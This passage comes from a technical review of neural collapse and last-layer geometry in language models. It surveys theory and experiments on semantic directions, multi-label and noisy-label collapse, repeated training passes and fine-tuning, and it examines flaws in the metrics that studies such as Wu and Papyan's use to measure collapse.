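The proofs also assume at least as many dimensions as tokens, so the limit on the rank of $WH$ has no effect. The assumption does not limit the number of contexts, which can be far larger than $d$. Reducing the last layer of a ten-layer transformer from 128 dimensions to 64 on the 104-word data left the geometry fairly similar, though the loss approached its floor more slowly. The smaller layer has 1.6 tokens per dimension, compared with 65 in GPT-2.

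The paper acknowledges that today's large models do not reach the lowest possible loss on their training data either. In its experiments, the final pattern appeared early in training, long before the loss converged. If that also happens in large models, the theory could describe them better than its assumptions suggest.

### Directions of meaning

A singular value decomposition writes the centred table as a sum of simple patterns,

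$$\tilde S=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $u_k$ gives a number to every token, $v_k$ gives a number to every context, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pattern. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, propose that these patterns are the directions along which a language model organises meaning. They illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the second separates mammals from other animals. No label in the data mentions animals or plants. The distinction arises because dogs and sharks can complete many of the same sentences, and dogs and tulips cannot.

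If training minimises squared error from a small random start, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value $\sigma_k$, so the model learns strong patterns first. This has not been proved for cross-entropy, but a two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences learned in a similar order. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer properties, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. By contrast, in balanced classification with one label per input, all the singular values are equal, so no distinction between classes is learned before any other.

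On more natural data, most single directions had no obvious meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts from TinyStories, and did the same with Wikipedia text. They grouped words by the signs of their entries in the five to seven strongest patterns. Some groups were easy to recognize as past-tense verbs or proper names in the stories, and as months or numbers in the Wikipedia text. This is suggestive, but five to seven signs give 32 to 128 possible groups, and they say that only some are coherent. People also identified the meanings by looking at the most typical words, which makes it easy to see a category after the fact. Ordinary k-means clustering along the same directions also produced groups of past-tense verbs, names and numbers, so the result does not depend on using signs.

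The method also found groups with recognisable meanings in GPT-2. The full table for GPT-2's training text would have been too large to build, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis decomposed the model's token vectors instead. The experiment shows that these vectors contain such groups, which is a weaker result than predicting the groups from the data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also suggest that when a model has fewer dimensions than tokens, training keeps the $d$ strongest patterns and drops the rest. So far, only an experiment with squared error on artificial data supports this.

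Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, relates token vectors to contexts without assuming that the loss has reached its floor. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the vectors of two tokens. Let $\Gamma$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of contexts in which they occur, which is 0 if these are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under some regularity conditions,

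$$\sqrt{1-e^{-cD}}-\sqrt{\epsilon/p}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Gamma}\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-CD}}+\sqrt{\epsilon/p},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants, $\epsilon$ is the loss above the floor and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. Here the floor is that of the true distribution of text, not of one training set. Tokens with similar contexts thus have nearby vectors, up to an error that grows as the token gets rarer. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

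The bound restricts a token's vector only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than $p$. An average GPT-2 token has a frequency of about 0.00002, so the model's loss would have to be within 0.00002 of the floor. For the most common token, which makes up about 9% of the text under Zipf's law, within 0.09 would be enough. Geometric evidence about meaning is therefore best supported for common tokens, which is consistent with findings that rare tokens' vectors partly reflect their frequency.

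### Pictures with several labels, and with wrong ones

A photograph can also have more than one correct label, for example when it shows both a cat and a bird. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers trained on such pictures. The loss adds up the cross-entropy for each correct label, which has the same effect as including the picture once labelled "cat" and once labelled "bird". The loss is lowest when the classifier gives each of the two labels a probability of one half, so the picture resembles a context with two equally frequent next tokens.

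In the unconstrained features model, Li and colleagues proved that the representations of pictures with one label still form a simplex ETF. The representation of a picture with several labels points along the sum of those labels' weight vectors. For example, if three classes have weight vectors 120 degrees apart, the representation of a picture of a cat and a bird lies midway between the cat and bird vectors, 60 degrees from each and directly opposite the third. The same rule holds in the symmetric case for language.

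The theorem requires at least $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. It also requires balanced classes among pictures with the same number of labels, though there may be many more pictures with one label than with two. In language, the corresponding condition would be that every token is the only possible next token in equally many contexts. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* points out that this is far from true. The possible next tokens of a context also differ in frequency, while all the labels of a picture count equally.

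Four network architectures moved towards the predicted arrangement on multi-label versions of MNIST and CIFAR10, and so did ResNets on street numbers from SVHN. On MNIST the pattern persisted after Li and colleagues removed all the pictures with one pair of labels. On one version of CIFAR10, assigning each new picture the label set with the nearest mean identified all its labels correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a standard method that trains a separate classifier for each label. So a method based on class means can still work when inputs have several correct labels, if it has a mean for each set of labels.

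Wrong labels are a different matter. If each picture occurs once, with one label that may be wrong, the entropy floor is zero and a large network can fit every label. That is why classifiers trained on random labels still collapse. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, asked what this does to new pictures. They trained networks with nine hidden layers to tell two classes apart, using pictures from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, and replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones. (With two classes, about half of the replacements are correct by chance.)

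A network that fits a wrong label has to move the picture's representation away from those of similar pictures. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the representations of mislabelled training pictures ended up from the mean for test pictures of their original class. The larger this distance, the more the representations of test pictures spread out within each class. Under cross-entropy, the relation was roughly linear until the distance became large. Label smoothing reduced memorisation of the wrong labels and nearly always improved test accuracy.

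A context that occurs only once in a text is similar to these pictures. Its one recorded continuation is correct but may be unlikely, and a network that fits it exactly has to separate that context from others that mean nearly the same thing.

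## Unique contexts, short training and fine-tuning

Long contexts rarely repeat in a real training set, so the ambiguity of language may explain less of the training error than it seems to. The set's entropy floor should be close to zero, and a large enough network could reach zero training error by memorising the text. On this view, the training error of language models stays high mainly because training stops early. Language models would then fail to meet neural collapse's premise that training continues past zero error, rather than its premise about labels.

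### How often contexts repeat

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, provide figures on how quickly contexts become unique. For each prediction in a set of trivia questions, they looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text. It was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases and longer than eight in only 1.3%. In a stretch of 1,024 tokens, all but eight predictions have a context of more than eight tokens, so nearly all of GPT-2's training examples should have a single label. (People do copy passages on the web, but a copied passage usually keeps its continuation.)

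A model can take advantage of a context being unique only if it sees that context again. On the first pass, every example is new, so the network does best by predicting how often each token follows contexts of that kind, as it would with soft labels. By the fiftieth pass, it can do better by telling the individual contexts apart and predicting the token recorded after each one.

Which theory fits better therefore depends on the number of passes over the training data. With one pass, the soft-label theory is more accurate, even though every context in the training set has one label. With many passes, training looks more like image classification.

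### Similarity first, collapse later

When each context has a single label, neural collapse would erase all similarity between contexts with different labels, yet language models clearly represent such similarities. Zhao and colleagues propose that the similarities appear early in training and that collapse removes them only much later.

The study's simplest artificial language has 800 inputs and eight labels, which combine two colours with four shapes. An input such as "768, dark red, small circle" never names the colour or shape category itself. The representational similarity analysis uses two hypothetical matrices with one entry for each pair of inputs. The semantic matrix counts shared attributes: 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square. The collapse matrix has a 1 for pairs with the same label and a 0 for all others.

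The largest transformer, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, closely matched the semantic matrix at epoch 30. In some models the correlation was close to 1. This correlation then declined, while the correlation with the collapse matrix rose towards the end of training at epoch 10,000. Larger models followed the semantic matrix more closely early on and the collapse matrix more closely at the end. This rules out the explanation that a network groups red things together only because it is too small to separate them.

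The two matrices are correlated because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. With 100 inputs per label, the correlation is exactly $5/7$, or about 0.71, so even a fully collapsed network would appear to have a lot of semantic structure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and found the same rise and fall.

They then tried two richer languages:

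- In the first, each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, and the categories of the subject and verb together determine that of the object. This imitates the way "The cat devoured the" suggests "tuna" rather than "cookie". The verb categories have unequal frequencies, following Zipf's law. Semantic structure again appeared by epoch 30 and later weakened, but some similarities between different labels remained at the end, perhaps because of the unequal frequencies.
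- In the second, brackets mark a tree structure, and the category of the last token depends on an earlier token that the tree picks out, not on one at a fixed position. Semantic structure took longer to peak and was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, most clearly in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

A simplified model explains why similarity comes first. It represents an input by adding up one vector per token and rescaling the sum to length one. With the classifier weights fixed as a simplex ETF, and under some assumptions about the starting point, the first step of gradient descent moves the unscaled representation of an input with label $y$ approximately in the direction

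$$w_y+m\sum_j s_{yj}\,w_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs per label and $s_{yj}$ is the number of attributes that labels $y$ and $j$ share. The first term comes from the vector of the identifying number, which only one input uses. The sum comes from the colour and shape vectors, which learn from every input with that colour or shape. With 100 inputs per label, the sum dominates. The steps for two labels of the same colour then have a cosine of about 0.43, and the steps for labels that share neither attribute have one of about −0.71. After full collapse, both cosines would be −0.14.

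The identifying numbers eventually matter because they let the network adjust each representation separately. With the rescaling, the representations form a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF) if gradient descent reaches the global minimum. Without it, the same model keeps its semantic structure until the end of training.

These experiments show that a network can learn similarities between contexts even if no two labels share a context. They give little evidence of how far a real language model has moved from one geometry to the other. In the colour and shape language, each update uses all 800 inputs, so 10,000 epochs are only 10,000 updates. Many language models receive more updates than that in a single pass through their training data, but each update uses new text. We therefore cannot tell from the number of epochs which stage a language model has reached.

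The artificial languages have only one prediction per sequence, so they also leave out the short contexts at the start of a passage, which in real text recur with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a model learns similarities from these short contexts and then uses them in longer ones, or whether the short contexts are too few to matter. Another simplification is that the identifying numbers don't help predict the label, whereas in real text the words that make a context unique often help predict what comes next.

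### The order in which networks learn statistics

Findings about the start of training may carry over to language models more easily, because they don't depend on reaching zero error or repeating examples. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that classifiers first use simple statistics of their inputs and only later more complex ones. For images, the simplest are the mean of each pixel within a class and the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together.

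Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 and on three imitations of it, then tested every copy on real CIFAR10 pictures. The crudest imitation was random noise with the correct means and covariances for each class. For about the first 50 updates, the network trained on noise was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. Networks trained on the two more realistic imitations matched its accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 updates. A vision transformer and a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet learned in a similar order. Refinetti and colleagues did not test language, or ImageNet as the target.

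In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data. They edited CIFAR10 pictures of one class to match the means and covariances of another class. After about 1,000 updates, one type of convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to that second class, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to these simple statistics.

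To extend the test to text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same mathematical role as means and covariances. If each token is a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0s elsewhere, the average of these vectors gives the token frequencies. The average product of two entries from neighbouring vectors gives the frequency of the corresponding pair of tokens. They then generated random text with the token or pair frequencies of real text, and measured the loss of Pythia, a family of public language models, on this text at many points in training.

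Pythia's loss on both kinds of random text first fell to a low point after 64 to 256 updates, earlier for text that matched only single-token frequencies. As in image classifiers, the loss then rose, until about update 1,024. Unlike in image classifiers, it fell again afterward, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to infer the kind of random sequence from its earlier tokens. In the largest model, the loss started to be lower on later tokens in a sequence at about the time this second fall began. An image classifier has no earlier tokens from which to make such an inference.

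A second test on text covered interactions among more than two tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made imitations of WikiText-103 that preserve interactions among only a limited number of tokens at once. They trained a small version of BERT on the real articles and tested it on the imitations. BERT is a transformer that fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For about 20 epochs, its losses on all the imitations were similar. Its loss on the simplest ones stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while its loss on the more complex ones kept falling. They found a similar order in experiments on next-token prediction.

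The order of learning is thus one of the better-supported cases of transfer, but the reason for it is uncertain. The position paper *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be more frequent. This is plausible, since token frequency affects learning speed, but the experiments above do not show whether simple patterns are learned first because they are simple or because they are frequent. A direct test would need training data in which some complex patterns are more common than simple ones.

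The geometry of language models also changes during training in ways that balanced image classifiers may not share. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of last-layer representations, roughly the number of dimensions they spread across. In the public Pythia and OLMo-2 model families, the effective rank first fell, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. In a small linear model, the later fall occurred only when class frequencies were unequal and there were fewer dimensions than classes.

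### Repeated passes over scarce text

As high-quality text becomes scarce, developers have more reason to repeat it, which makes pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) more like the way people train image classifiers. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that the training loss keeps falling with more passes over the text, but the loss on new text is lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes. Larger models reach this point sooner. Developers who want a good language model would therefore stop there, while the training loss is still falling.

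The best number of passes depends on the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports the claim in its title with a theory of linear regression and language-model training runs. This may help explain why one reproduction of GPT-2 can make about 33 passes over 9 billion tokens. Repetition also helps when developers continue training an existing model on a small specialist collection. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), several passes over mathematical text improved accuracy, but too many made the model worse.

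*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, tolerate repeated data much better than models that predict the next token. This is probably because each pass corrupts the text differently, so the model never sees quite the same example twice. Random crops and flips vary images in a similar way, and Papyan and colleagues left them out of their neural collapse experiments. Recreating the conditions of those experiments therefore requires repeating the data without varying them between passes.

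### Fine-tuning to zero error

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can reach zero training error. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens each. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. The benchmark scores below are averages over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

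| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B: training tokens correct | Olmo3-7B: benchmark score | Qwen3-4B: training tokens correct | Qwen3-4B: benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

This confirms the central claim of the unique-contexts objection, that a language model can memorise long texts token by token. The larger model kept its benchmark score while doing so, even though its loss on new solutions rose. Part of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer cannot be correct. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% in models trained for 32 passes.

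Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure the geometry of the representations, so we don't know whether the representations collapsed. Even if they did, they could not have formed a simplex ETF, because the vocabulary is too large. We also don't know how common such thorough memorisation is, since many developers fine-tune on millions of examples and have less reason to repeat each one dozens of times.

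### Text classifiers and reward models

Classifiers of whole texts meet more of the conditions for neural collapse, since they usually have a few classes and one label per text. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ResNet-50 on two image tasks, classifying birds and the hair colour of celebrities.

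Hill and colleagues wanted to explain why fitting a new last layer on held-out data often reduces errors caused by misleading cues. For example, a network may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, and so misclassify a waterbird on land. They suspected that neural collapse was the reason. If the training representations shrink onto class means that typical pictures dominate, the original last layer would take little account of atypical pictures.

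However, the networks had not collapsed. The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them fell during the first few epochs and then stayed fairly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratio on training data stayed within a factor of ten of the ratio on held-out data. Hill and colleagues found a simpler explanation: the remedy works when the held-out data contain a better balance of typical and atypical examples.

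Unequal classes cannot fully explain the lack of collapse, because the sentence-pair dataset is balanced. Short training is a more likely reason, since the transformers in which Súkeník and colleagues saw collapse on film reviews had trained for 5,000 epochs. The choice of measurement may also matter. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features (49 × 2,048) for ResNet-50, so they seem to have measured the features at 49 positions in each picture before the network averages them. Judging by the numbers for BERT, they probably also included the vectors of all tokens. A bird's position in the picture could then count as variation within its class, even if the vector that reaches the last layer has collapsed.

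Reward models are another kind of text classifier. They score answers, and developers train them on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Nobody seems to have measured neural collapse in them, but the unconstrained features model predicts it if each answer occurs in only one pair. Let $w$ be the weights of the last layer, and $h_+$ and $h_-$ the representations of the preferred and rejected answers. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot(h_+-h_-)})$, which falls as the gap between the two scores widens. The gap widens with the smallest weight decay penalty when $h_+$ is a positive multiple of $w$ and $h_-$ equals $-h_+$. All preferred answers would then share one representation and all rejected answers another, which is neural collapse with two classes. But an answer that people prefer in some pairs and reject in others can't have either representation.

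### Collapse measures in debiased models

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, looked for signs of collapse in versions of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce gender bias. They compared three such versions with the original on 425 gender-related words. Of the four standard properties of collapse, only the alignment between class means and classifier weights changed consistently. The cosine between the two varied less from word to word in all three debiased models. Its standard deviation fell from 0.096 to 0.070 in one model and by 0.006 or 0.007 in the others. Variation within classes fell in one model and rose in the other two.

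This is rather weak evidence that debiased models are more collapsed. A smaller standard deviation means the cosines are more alike, but they could all be low, whereas neural collapse requires them to approach 1. The change is also not always specific to gender. In one model, the standard deviation fell by 0.013 over the whole vocabulary, about twice as much as for gender words. Xu and colleagues point out that BERT violates the usual conditions for neural collapse, since it has 30,522 tokens in 768 dimensions, the tokens occur with unequal frequency, and the loss stays above zero.

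They also redefined two of the measures, replacing class means with classifier weights, after the original ones gave inconsistent results. One new measure improved in all three models and the other in only two. They then added a penalty that encourages collapse during fine-tuning, and report that it reduces bias across several debiasing methods. That result could be useful even if debiased models do not collapse by themselves.

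### Effective rank after several stages of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model in several stages, and two studies disagree about what this does to its representations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety in turn. The effective rank of its representations, as a share of the number of dimensions, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Its score on a new task after a fixed amount of further training also fell, from 71.0 to 60.7. These figures come from one sequence of stages in one model family, so they don't show that the lower rank caused the worse learning.

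Li and colleagues instead found that effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning of a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It rose again when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell only during reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The results could differ because Liu and colleagues mostly used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and measured representations at many positions in each text. Li and colleagues used only the last position.

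Liu and colleagues call the loss of rank "representation collapse", but it differs from neural collapse. Neural collapse with $K$ classes leaves at most $K-1$ dimensions, so it would reduce a two-class classifier's representations to a line. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the class means could fill the whole space even if every context's representation had moved onto the mean for its next token. A fall in effective rank is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for neural collapse in a language model.

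## Measurements of neural collapse in language models

Language models violate every condition for neural collapse at once, while the theories mostly relax one condition at a time, so researchers have to measure what the last layer of a real model looks like. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models and found that the larger and better-trained ones come closer to collapse. A 2026 study of 14 language models found instead that most of the variation within a class is information the model needs, so more training should not remove it. Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, which both studies had to adapt from image classifiers.

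### 230 models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan used 2.1 million stories from TinyStories, which give about 470 million predictions. Only 29,233 of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens occur in the stories, and the task has one class for each. They chose simple text because models of this size could not write coherent sentences after training on WikiText-103.

The models are transformers with a width (the dimension $d$ of the last layer) of 64, 128, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024, and with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. Wu and Papyan trained each of these 30 shapes for 1, 3 and 10 passes over the stories, with weak (0.0005) and strong (0.1) weight decay. The largest model has 205 million parameters. The narrowest models have 457 classes per dimension, and the widest have 29, fewer than GPT-2's 65.

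Let $\mu_c$ be the class mean of token $c$, $\sigma_c^2$ the average squared distance of its representations from that mean, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the class means. Let $\hat\mu_c$ be $\mu_c-\bar\mu$ rescaled to length one. Several of the measures use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

- For the shrinking of each class (NC1), Wu and Papyan average the following quantity over all pairs of tokens, with $k=2$:
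$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^k}.$$
The first factor is a standard measure called class-distance normalised variance. They added the second to give more weight to tokens that are easy to confuse.
- For equal lengths, they take the coefficient of variation of $\log\|\mu_c-\bar\mu\|$.
- For equal angles, they take the coefficient of variation of the cosines $\hat\mu_c\cdot\hat\mu_{c'}$.
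- A simplex ETF is impossible here, so they also measure hyperspherical uniformity, the even spread that theorists propose for many classes. The measure is the coefficient of variation of $\log\left(1/\|\hat\mu_c-\hat\mu_{c'}\|\right)$.
- For alignment (NC3, or self-duality), they average the cosine between $w_c$ and $\hat\mu_c$, which should approach 1.
- Uniform duality is a weaker property that they introduce themselves. It is the coefficient of variation of those same cosines, which can be small even if they are all low.
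- For the nearest-mean rule (NC4), they count how often the model's top prediction on new stories is also the token with the nearest class mean.

### Scale, loss and random seeds

Most of the measures moved towards collapse in larger models and with more training. Variation within tokens fell more with width than with depth, and levelled off after about six passes. Strong weight decay brought the models closer to collapse than weak weight decay did.

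Two measures did not follow this pattern. Alignment increased with training but showed no clear trend with width or depth, and the variation of the cosines between class means grew in larger models. Even the best models were far from collapsed. Their average alignment was only about 0.4, and the nearest class mean matched the model's top prediction for about a third of tokens. That rate is far above chance, but in the image classifiers studied in 2020 the two almost always agreed.

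The table shows how closely each measure tracks the loss on new stories. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the measure predicts the loss perfectly.

| Property | $R^2$, 230 models | $R^2$, 21 repeated runs | p-value, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small variation within tokens | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
| Equal angles | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
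| Alignment | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Uniform duality | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.9784 |
| Nearest-mean agreement | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The high values in the first column are weaker evidence of a link between collapse and loss than they seem. Larger models have a lower loss, so anything that changes steadily with size will correlate with loss. Wu and Papyan report an $R^2$ of 0.86 even for the average log-length of the class means, which is not a property of collapse.

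The repeated runs remove this problem. Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a model with two layers and 768 dimensions, varying only the random order of the data. They then randomly shuffled the losses among the copies 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

Five of the seven correlations have p-values below 0.05. Three also pass the stricter threshold of $0.05/7\approx0.007$, which is more appropriate for seven tests: even spread, alignment and nearest-mean agreement. Uniform duality fits the loss well across model sizes but not at all within one size, while alignment is about equally informative in both cases. Wu and Papyan conclude that uniform duality may simply reflect a model's capacity.

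They also suggest that collapse may independently contribute to good performance on new text. The repeated runs are consistent with this but can't establish it, because a run that happens to fit the stories better could have both a lower loss and a geometry closer to collapse without one causing the other.

Wu and Papyan also acknowledge that their repeated runs cover one small architecture, trained for a single pass over the data with weak weight decay. They note that they did not study fine-tuned models or performance on practical tasks, and that their measures may not suit language modelling.

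They also show how the measures might help interpret individual tokens. They report that in their most thoroughly trained model, fifteen words with several meanings, such as "ring", "bank" and "light", have class means unusually close to the global mean, at an average distance of about 81 compared with 107 for all tokens. Wu and Papyan attribute this to the conflicting meanings. But the 14-model study found that common tokens lie closer to the global mean in every model it examined, and words like "light", "well" and "left" are common, so frequency could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with equally common words that have fewer meanings.

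### An average that training cannot change

In a simplex ETF of $K$ vectors, every cosine is $-\frac{1}{K-1}$. An average cosine between class means close to this value is almost worthless as evidence of collapse. To prove this, let $v_1,\dots,v_K$ be any $K$ vectors after subtracting their mean.

1. The $v_k$ add up to zero, so $\big\|\sum_k v_k\big\|^2=0$.
2. Expanding the square gives $\sum_k\|v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\neq k}v_j\cdot v_k=0$.
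3. If every $v_k$ has length $r$, the $K(K-1)$ inner products therefore average $-\frac{r^2}{K-1}$, and the cosines average $-\frac{1}{K-1}$.

This proof makes no assumptions about training. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have an average pairwise cosine of $-\frac13$, the same as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, although these four vectors fall on only two points. A simplex ETF also requires the individual cosines to be equal.

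An earlier version of the 14-model study made this mistake. It grouped tokens into ten categories, found an average cosine of about $-0.10$ between the category means, and presented this as evidence of an emerging simplex ETF, whose ideal value is $-0.111$. Random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

The identity also weakens one of Wu and Papyan's smaller findings, that the average cosine between tokens falls to a plateau of about 0.001 in larger models. With 29,233 class means of equal length, the average would be $-0.00003$ whatever the model had learned, so the plateau gives little information about angles.

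Wu and Papyan's measure of equal angles is better because it captures variation, which the identity does not determine. But it divides the standard deviation by an average that is nearly zero, so its values reach the thousands. They suggest that the measure rises in larger models because similarity becomes concentrated in certain pairs of tokens, but a small change in the average could produce the same rise. The standard deviation alone would have been easier to interpret. The evidence from image classifiers still holds, because the individual cosines in those models approached the predicted value.

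### Measures that depend on length

Wu and Papyan's measure of variation within tokens has a different problem, which is that it depends on how long the representations are. The standard version divides one squared distance by another, so it has no units, but the extra factor with $k=2$ gives their measure units of one over length squared.

Suppose two tokens each have $\sigma^2=8$ and their class means are 4 apart. If we double every representation and halve every classifier weight, all the scores $w_c\cdot h$ stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions.

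| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ of each token | 8 | 32 |
| Distance between the class means | 4 | 8 |
| Standard measure ($k=0$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wu and Papyan's measure ($k=2$) | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The second measure falls to a quarter of its value although nothing about the clustering has changed.

This matters because the class means get longer in larger and better-trained models. In Wu and Papyan's plots, the average logarithm of their length rises from about 2 to about 4. If distances between the means grow in proportion, the extra factor alone lowers the logarithm of the measure by 4. The plotted values fall by about 6, from roughly $-2$ to $-8$, so about two-thirds of the apparent shrinking may come from longer vectors. This is a rough estimate from the range of the plots.

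The measure of equal lengths has a similar flaw. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor adds a constant to every logarithm, which raises the mean but not the standard deviation. The coefficient of variation then falls, even though the relative differences in length are unchanged. The plotted values fall from about 0.12 to 0.06 while the mean logarithm rises from about 2 to 4. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.24 at both ends, so the trend towards equal lengths may be entirely due to the growing mean.

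An earlier version of the 14-model study reported a false trend. It measured variation within categories of tokens, also with $k=2$, and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The models' ranking on this measure matched their ranking by perplexity exactly. With the standard measure, the trend is flat or slightly reversed.

The study attributes a factor of 64 to the models' widths, which range from 512 to 4,096. This is the square of the eightfold ratio between the widths, which assumes that lengths grow in proportion to width. If the coordinates kept their typical size, lengths would grow with the square root of the width and the factor would be 8. The result with the standard measure does not depend on how lengths grow, so it is stronger evidence than either calculation.

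Wu and Papyan's other conclusions are safer because alignment, uniform duality and nearest-mean agreement do not change when all representations grow by the same factor. The measure of even spread does not change either, because it uses vectors of length one.

Some improvement in even spread with width would occur without any learning, because random directions become more evenly spread as the number of dimensions grows. For random directions, the measure would be about 0.18 in 64 dimensions and 0.05 in 1,024. The models' values range from about 1 down to about 0.2. Wider models have more evenly spread class means, but these remain less evenly spread than random vectors, as one would expect if related tokens stay close together. The repeated runs are better evidence that even spread goes with a lower loss, because they hold width fixed.

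### Context, token and category

The 14-model study avoids units by dividing the total variance into shares. It sorts tokens into categories, usually with k-means clustering of the class means. For a representation $h$ of token $c$ in category $k$, with category mean $m_k$ and overall mean $\mu$, the difference from the overall mean has three parts:

$$h-\mu=(h-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-m_k)+(m_k-\mu).$$

The first part depends on the context in which a given token appears, the second on the token's identity within its category, and the third on the category. When each mean weights all its examples equally, the cross terms average to zero and the three variances add up to the total variance.

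Apart from one degenerate model, context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance. Differences between ten categories account for only 4 to 12%, and token identity makes up the rest. In a fully collapsed classifier, context would account for nothing. The shares are stable across a hundredfold range of model sizes, which contradicts the idea that larger models are closer to collapse in this respect. (The models also differ in training data and family, so this comparison is less controlled than Wu and Papyan's.)

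These figures are for the second-to-last layer. The model also uses that layer's vectors to process later positions in the text, so some of the variation may be unrelated to the next token.

Clustering also exaggerates how distinct the categories are. In one set of tests, the real category labels reduced variation within categories 20- to 31-fold compared with shuffled labels. But k-means achieved a 12- to 25-fold reduction on random Gaussian data with the same covariance and no linguistic structure. Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from running k-means on data that vary more in some directions than in others.

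### Weight decay and the size of a category

Categories also differ in how many distinct tokens they contain. A language has few determiners and many nouns. The 14-model study argues that the number of distinct tokens in a category affects the geometry through weight decay, regardless of how often the tokens occur.

Write each token's classifier weights as $w_c=\bar w_k+\delta_c$, where $\bar w_k$ is the average for its category and the $\delta_c$ in each category add up to zero. If category $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, the weight decay penalty is proportional to

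$$\sum_c\|w_c\|^2=\sum_k n_k\,\|\bar w_k\|^2+\sum_c\|\delta_c\|^2.$$

The weight penalty counts $\bar w_k$ once for each vocabulary token in the category. A category vector of a given length therefore adds 100 times as much to the penalty for 2,000 nouns as for 20 determiners, even if both groups make up the same amount of text.

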